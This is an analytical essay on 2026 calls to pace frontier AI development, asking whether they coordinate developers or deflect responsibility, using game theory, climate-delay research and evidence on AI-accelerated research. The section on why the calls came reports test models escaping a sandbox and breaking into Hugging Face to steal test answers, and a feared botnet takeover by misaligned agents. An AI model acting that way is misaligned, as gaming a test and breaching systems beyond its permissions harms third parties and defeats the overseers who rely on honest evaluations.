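# Calls to pace frontier AI development: coordination or deflection?

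## What are the calls to pace frontier AI, and what do they ask for?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A few American companies do most of that work, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with Chinese developers some months behind. Their progress depends on research ideas and on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. In 2026 several heads of these companies, and more than a thousand of their employees, began to say publicly that frontier AI should develop more slowly, or that the world should at least be able to slow it. They also said that no company or country can do this alone. Supporters regard these calls as a first step out of the AI race. Critics think the people making them are shifting responsibility to governments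 and rivals, or protecting their own position.

The worry behind the calls is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Rodriguez describes this loop in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its current model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, and its successor arrives sooner still. Each round also leaves staff less time to check a model before it starts helping to build the next one. Some writers, such as The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, keep the term for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human involved. Others, such as Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, apply it as soon as AI takes over meaningful parts of the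 work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the looser sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

People in this debate often treat pacing, a pause and a moratorium as the same thing. Pacing means deliberately keeping capability gains slower than they could be, without stopping development. Amodei, for example, would like the United States and its adversaries to accept a speed limit for models capable of recursive self-improvement. The Indian newspaper DT Next summarized this as slowing progress from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, while models continue to improve. A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier capabilities. OpenAI carried out a small one in 2026, when it halted the training of a single model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, according to *Should frontier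 AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. A moratorium is a binding ban on a kind of development, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Senator Bernie Sanders wants one, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described his push to make the most advanced AI illegal as the more extreme alternative to what the companies now propose.

### Outsiders ask for a stop, 2023 and 2025

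The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. If the labs did not act quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit whether the labs followed them. The signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year, but none of the leading labs paused.

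In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the institute's earlier call, the statement had no six-month term and didn't use a particular model as a benchmark. The signers also named no government or agency to impose the prohibition or decide when the conditions had been met. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, along with political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

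### The employees' statement, July 2026

The next call asked for much less. Employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of three short paragraphs, on 28 July 2026, and it soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

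Support was uneven across companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a count by Andrew Trask that compared signatures with LinkedIn staff numbers. Trask found 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). SpaceXAI was notably absent. Most employees did not sign, but a far larger share of the best-known ones did.

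The signers say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that governments, industry and society may therefore need "the option to buy time". In their view, each company and each country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and governmental tools.

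The signers ask only that Washington help build a way to slow AI development. They don't ask anyone to use it, name a date or level of capability at which slowing should begin, or promise anything on behalf of their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI backed the statement in similar terms, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted by thezvi. Anthropic tied its support to research it published in June, in which it described its Claude models as writing most of the company's new code and warned that the world had no means of deliberately pacing the resulting acceleration.

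The request is narrow enough that people with very different opinions signed it. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the statement's website that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow down. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes the governance side will not grow too large. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but considers it negligent to have no plan for one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly because it makes the possible need for coordination common knowledge. He would like the labs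 to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

A signature is therefore good evidence that someone inside the industry thinks preparation is worthwhile, but poor evidence that they want slower development now. thezvi, who supports the statement, thinks it could attract such a broad list of signatories because it separates preparing from acting, and complained that opponents immediately ignored that distinction. Schulman's comment is still awkward for the companies, because the statement is addressed only to Washington and he was pointing out work that the labs could begin themselves.

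### Amodei's essay, September 2026

In July, Amodei had signed a request for the means to slow down. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, where he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Under his proposal, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align each model (make its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend) and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei set out three steps, each addressed to different people.

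The first step is for every frontier company to give a team of outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access much like that of its own employees. The evaluators could then check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of the other companies. The commitment to outside inspection does not by itself require Anthropic to slow development.

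Amodei includes the limits on speed in the step he calls democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this coordination could break competition law, so he wants governments to support it. In a later passage, quoted in the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while laws are on their way.

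Amodei argues that the lead of American companies limits how much the democracies can slow down through this coordination alone. A lead is the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. If the democracies slow down by more than that, he writes in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, unpaced Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore also calls for widening the lead through tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and stronger protection against theft and unauthorised copying of American models. He expects a longer lead over the next three to five years to make later limits easier to negotiate.

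The remaining step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible and each side can check the other. According to DT Next, Amodei ranks the options by difficulty. The most feasible would be a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The hardest would be an agreement to hold back or pause AI development as a whole, which he thinks unlikely because compliance would be so difficult to verify. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He also outlined legislation that would include speed limits, and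 noted that the White House had by then advocated steps similar to his in an accord with the industry.

Amodei sees a stronger case for slowing down now than in 2023, when he did not support a proposed pause. He wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and researchers can learn from it. Amodei believes that if slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

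Amodei's argument is plausible when applied to experiments, but less convincing as an account of the 2023 letter. Its signers wanted to use the six months to develop shared safety protocols and independent audits, which doesn't require having an advanced model to study. These proposals are also close to the common standards and outside evaluators that Amodei asks for now. His argument explains why time is more useful to alignment researchers in 2026 than it was in 2023, but it doesn't show that the earlier time would have been wasted.

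Three of his chief competitors agreed within nine hours. Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. Berkowitz, who compiled this timeline, wrote that it might be remembered as the day AI changed, but that it was still unclear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" means.

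The executives who endorsed pacing probably did not all mean the same thing. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, and explained that progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be. That is pacing as Amodei describes it. But Altman saw less need for government help, and wrote the next day that companies could start without new legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk was therefore describing something other than pacing, because capabilities inside a company can grow just as fast when it withholds a model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors and efforts "to make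 this more than just talk", The Indian Express reported, but insisted that a handful of entities must not control the frontier. Neither of the governments that matter most joined in. President Donald Trump refused a slowdown and China's *Global Times* attacked the proposal, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Why the calls came in 2026

One of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind was a run of security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Other developers, including Anthropic, reported similar but less severe incidents over the summer. The damage was small, but Amodei worried about what a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents would do. He feared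 that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Outsiders could say little about this at the time. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but code is only one part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

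METR published better evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, including results for unreleased models, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). They found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Indian Express), so the company had made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

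The headline estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Rodriguez reports METR's own overall range as 1.3 to 3. But Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. If they were even roughly right, very little of that gain appeared in the benchmark scores.

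METR's assessment mostly supports Amodei's argument. The acceleration is probably real, AI is probably its main cause by now, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. His dating fits less well, because METR places the change of pace in October 2025, well before the summer he mentions. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more at the start. The assessment covers only one company, so it doesn't establish that the whole industry has sped up as much.

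Anthropic has also set its own threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capabilities. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speed to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. On 10 November, the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

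Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR did disclose its conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's findings and conceded that the redactions make its work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give rivals a road map. A company would have reason to withhold such details whether it wanted the whole field to slow down or wanted to stay ahead of its competitors.

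## What would make such a call coordination, and what would make it deflection?

A call to pace frontier AI helps coordination if it makes several developers or governments more likely to hold back together. It is deflection if it moves responsibility, attention or pressure away from the caller, whether or not the caller is sincere. People arguing about the 2026 calls tend to conflate three separate questions: whether the caller is sincere, what the call does, and who gains from it.

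Several critics accept that the calls are sincere but still object to them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. He also thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions outweigh his worry, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, conceded that the executives' warnings deserve attention but did not want them to design the safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*. Alberto defends Amodei, arguing that having investors to satisfy doesn't stop someone from caring about other things, and that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about.

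A sincere call can deflect. Suppose the head of a company honestly believes that only governments can slow the race and says so repeatedly, while the company develops AI at full speed. The public then looks to the government for a remedy and asks less of the company, even though nobody has lied. A self-interested call can also coordinate. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine two firms that share a market. One says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Both want only higher profits, at their customers' expense, but if both cut output, the proposal has coordinated them. Competition law discourages such talk for that reason. An AI company that expected to profit from a slower race could help bring one about in the same way, and the result might still be regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it should restrain.

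### How words alone can help

John Schulman, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, valued it for helping to establish common knowledge. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without it, researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic could all have worried about automated research while each assumed that rivals would treat a proposal to slow down as weakness. That assumption became harder to hold once senior scientists at all three companies had signed and each knew that the others had seen the list. Raising the subject with a rival became less risky. But the signers promised nothing on behalf of their employers, so the list didn't show that any company would hold back.

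A conditional promise goes further, because a company commits to slowing down if its rivals do too. The company doesn't risk being the only one to slow down, and its rivals know what they would get in return. Such a promise can break a deadlock in which everyone is waiting for someone else, provided the condition is clear and each side can see whether the other has met it.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, isn't bound by it, and can't be checked on it. A costly signal is an action that reveals something about the person who takes it, because someone in a different position would not find it worthwhile. Farrell and Rabin explain the difference with a job applicant. If able people prefer demanding work and less able people prefer easier work, the applicant can state her ability and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job also pays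 better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, everyone will claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. An able applicant then has to do something a less able one would not, such as finishing a hard course of study. For an AI company, endorsing an essay about pacing is cheap talk, while delaying a valuable model may be a costly signal.

How much cheap talk conveys also depends on the audience. Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring it can always be rational. If nobody listens, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and that carelessness justifies not listening. They consider this outcome absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie. A public that dismissed every call to pace AI as marketing could still produce it, and would lose whatever information the honest calls contained.

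### When cheap talk works and when it fails

Whether talk can produce restraint depends on what each side would gain by racing while the other holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Farrell and Rabin give payoffs for two people who choose high or low effort in a joint enterprise. The same payoffs can describe two AI developers, A and B, choosing between restraint and racing. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

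| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 7 by holding back. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 6 each, although they would get 7 each if both held back. If A announces that it will hold back, the announcement gives it no reason to follow through. A would like B to believe the announcement even if it were false, because A always gains when B holds back. But even if B believed it, B would still do better by racing.

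In a trust game, each side prefers to restrain itself if the other does, but fears being the only one to do so. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but either can catch rabbits alone.

| Trust game | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here A gets 9 by matching B's restraint and only 8 by racing. If B races, however, A gets 7 by racing too and nothing by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is p, restraint is worth 9p to A and racing is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice only if p is above 87.5%. An announcement by B that raised A's confidence from 80% to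 90% would change A's best choice even though the payoffs stayed the same. B would also have a reason to keep its word, as long as it expected A to hold back too.

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk would work even in this game. A developer that intends to race gets 8 if it persuades the other to hold back and 7 if it fails, so it would promise restraint just as an honest developer would. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talk would still help considerably to bring about joint restraint. Much depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back, so talk is more effective when the developers can also check on each other. If A could spot B's racing early and respond, for example, holding back alone might pay 6 instead of 0, and A would then need only slightly better than even odds that B would keep its promise.

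Repetition can make promises work in a prisoner's dilemma too. The two firms that offer to cut output can each keep it low until the other cheats, then return to full production. If both care enough about future profits, neither gains by cheating. Frontier developers also face each other repeatedly, with each new model. But the threat to retaliate works only if each developer can tell when the other cheats, and it no longer deters cheating if one round can decide the race, as some people fear would happen with recursive self-improvement.

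*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust game, because the dangers make cooperation better for each state than racing ahead of a cooperative rival. That holds only for players who believe in the danger. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and said that whoever wins with AI wins. To someone who thinks that way, racing probably looks better whatever China does. If warnings persuade a rival that winning the race would itself be dangerous, they can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, which would help coordination in a way that neither table includes.

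### Four kinds of deflection

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) describes 12 arguments that admit climate change is a danger but still put off acting on it. They fall into four groups: redirecting responsibility, pushing solutions that change little, emphasising the downsides of policy, and surrendering to the problem. The researchers drew up the list from their own expertise and refined it with testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from four countries, but they did not measure how common or effective the arguments are. They stress that the arguments often contain partial truths and that people may use them in good faith, so they examine the features of an argument rather than the speaker's motives. Critics accuse the calls to pace AI of four kinds of deflection, three of which closely resemble arguments on that list.

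A caller can shift responsibility to governments or rivals. Lamb and colleagues call one form of this whataboutism. For example, a board member of a carmaker wanted agriculture included before land transport had to pay a carbon price, while an Irish farmers' association recommended cleaner cars as the first thing everyone could do. In a related form, the free-rider excuse, people object that others will take advantage of whoever goes first. Politicians can also deflect. When the heads of the AI companies asked for government help in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance replied, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can regulate themselves, as The Week reported. Still, the companies already control their own research schedules and release dates, as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*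 points out. A caller is deflecting if it uses the free-rider problem, though real, to avoid steps that would be safe to take alone.

A caller can also shift attention from harms AI causes now to harms it might cause later. This shift has no close counterpart among the climate arguments, and researchers have tested it in experiments.

A third kind of deflection is replacing binding rules with voluntary ones. Lamb and colleagues label the climate version "no sticks, just carrots" and give the example of Germany's Free Democratic Party, which praised efficiency but refused to prescribe sustainable behaviour by regulation. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, suspects that Amodei's proposals could pre-empt government regulation just as pressure for it is growing in Congress and among the public. There is reason to distrust voluntary restraint between competitors.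 Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, which cost lives. The article's more hopeful precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, involved scientific rivals more than commercial ones. But a voluntary measure is deflection only if it takes the place of a rule, and Amodei wants voluntary standards alongside laws. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads his proposals for legislation as a minimum, and notes that he opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws.

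Finally, a call can be advertising. Anyone who warns that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous is also telling customers and investors that it is powerful, and calling for restraint can make someone look responsible without giving anything up. Lamb and colleagues describe a similar habit as "all talk, little action". For example, when a member of parliament asked the British government a specific question about climate policy, the government described its record as world-leading and did not answer directly.

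The same typology fits opponents of pacing at least as well. Trump's objection that China would win has the form of the free-rider excuse. Lamb and colleagues also list the claim that change is impossible, which resembles both the view that no AI agreement could ever work and Amodei's remark that a pause is infeasible. Any of these claims may be true, so the resemblance is only a reason to ask for evidence. People who want more action can also cause delay. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, gives the example of insisting on transformational change to the exclusion of smaller steps. Someone who rejected every partial slowdown of AI and accepted only a full stop might have the same effect. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, looked for ways to tell an interest group's deliberate delay from a citizen's legitimate concern, since both may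 use the same words.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Within days of the 2023 pause letter, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply charging that the letter diverted attention from existing harms. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, study the harms of AI systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that its signers addressed none of the harms already under way. These included the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts accountability from the builders to the machines. They wanted regulation requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures.

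Later that year, *Nature* published an editorial with the same message, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, and TechRadar repeated the charge in September 2026. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into three claims: each supposed effect occurs, talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) causes it, and it takes something away from work on present harms. Investment in AI did rise, for instance, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT aroused interest in AI, which then led to more worry about existential risk. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

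If the charge is right about the public, people who read about catastrophe should become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had another 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that read nothing, participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk, all about immediate harms, or all about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how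 likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

The existential headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

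In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair, though the third study did not exactly repeat the second. Its participants rated every statement about immediate harms instead of just one.

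These experiments measure what people think just after reading a few headlines, not after months of repeated coverage, and the participants were members of the public, not legislators, editors or funders. Because participants were asked directly about present harms, the results don't show whether they would have thought of them unprompted. Participants can also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a parliament that spends a week of hearings on one has a week less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. On present evidence, talk of catastrophe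 probably doesn't make ordinary people care less about present harms. Whether it displaces work on those harms in institutions is unknown, and critics who say it does would need to identify the hearings, grants or bills that were lost.

### Five tests

Five questions can help distinguish coordination from deflection without knowing the caller's motives. The answers are matters of degree, and a call that only spreads common knowledge may be useful even if it does poorly on most of the questions.

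1. Does the caller bear a cost before others act? A cost that an insincere caller would refuse to pay turns cheap talk into a signal. It need not be a full unilateral slowdown, which would put the caller in the cell of the trust game that pays nothing. Outsiders may find the cost hard to judge. When Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, along with other measures, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Investors apparently did not expect to lose much by it, though a delay uses up research time whatever the share price does.

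2. Does the caller name a rate or a trigger? Without one, rivals have nothing to match and nobody can tell whether the caller has broken the promise. A number also lets critics judge its size. Once Amodei had promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could argue that this was far too short.

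3. Does the caller accept outside checking? Others can rely on a promise more if they can verify it, but much depends on who chooses the checkers, who pays them, and whether the company can send them away. Karpf notes that supervisors sit inside banks because governments require it and can impose fines. He expects evaluators without such backing to end up either taking jobs at the companies they assess or being no match for them.

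4. Does the caller state a condition that can be met? A company that will slow down once two named rivals accept the same limit has made an offer, and the rivals can take it up. A company that will slow down once every developer in the world has done so has given itself a permanent excuse. Lamb and colleagues complain in the same way about climate arguments that set unrealistic conditions for acting.

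5. Does the caller support binding rules? In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 for racing would reduce A's payoffs from racing to 6 and 4, below the 7 and 5 that it gets from restraint. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever B did, which no promise can achieve. A caller who asks for such a rule also gives up the freedom to change course later, while one who offers only voluntary standards keeps it. Support counts for less if the rule would weigh mainly on the caller's smaller competitors.

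## Why would a company not slow down on its own?

The heads of the AI companies usually argue that a company that slows down loses customers, staff and money, and that a less careful company then takes its place at the front. The total risk therefore hardly falls, they say, so only a rule for every company would help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a lab that slows alone as risking commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

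### Four claims and their weak points

A lot of money is at stake. Axios calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and links roughly 40% of the American stock market to it. But how much a company loses depends on how much it slows. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, noted that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Few customers would change supplier over two weeks, so the episode shows only that a company can withstand a short stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Yet Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race and had just had two profitable quarters. Slowing down may not drive staff away either. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices,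 though researchers who admire careful testing might still leave a company whose models fell far behind.

The second claim assumes that the company slowing down is more careful than whoever would overtake it. In a forum discussion of *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June research on automated AI development, one commenter pointed out that the company's leaders need this belief to justify racing, and thought they had good reasons for it. But every company can believe this about itself. Amodei also gave a reason to doubt this belief when he warned in his September essay against dismissing the Hugging Face incident as the failure of one company. If the leading companies are about equally careful, losing the lead to a rival hurts the company that loses it but has little effect on everyone else's safety.

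If one company slows down, the effect on total risk depends on how its rivals respond. They might speed up, carry on as before, or relax because they have one fewer competitor. The companies rarely say which they expect.

OpenAI supports a common rule for a different reason. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the company argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI innovation, rather than any single lab. That is a good reason for OpenAI not to set the pace for everyone, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't slow its own work. Anthropic's position is closer to the conditional promise that can break a deadlock. After dropping an earlier commitment to pause on its own, it wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

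### A model of three competing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the last two claims. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs going through a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that uses more compute for capabilities finishes sooner but has less time to learn about safety before its models become dangerous.

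A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three labs. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business and one also wins a prize, which stands for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

The prize makes the labs go too fast because each can gain by getting ahead, even though the three together gain nothing, since one of them will win at whatever pace they all keep. The shared hazard also makes them go too fast. Fast research at one lab endangers all three, but that lab considers only the possible loss of its own business.

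Gan compares the incentives by asking when another month of delay is worthwhile. Suppose that if every lab took an extra month, the cumulative hazard of catastrophe would fall by V. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint value would accept the month if V is at least r, the rate at which the labs discount later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A lab racing against others accepts its own month of delay only if

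V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A delay that cut the hazard by 5% a month would therefore be well worth it to the three labs together, yet each of them would refuse it.

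| Gan's scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

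Three racing labs thus take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule. Only the 69 months is a finding, since the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of labs come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and Gan describes them as judgments that illustrate a scenario. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and that the prize makes up half the industry's value, then sets κ at whatever level makes the labs choose that compute share. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain racing at the assumed speed, but it can't show that competition is what drives real labs.

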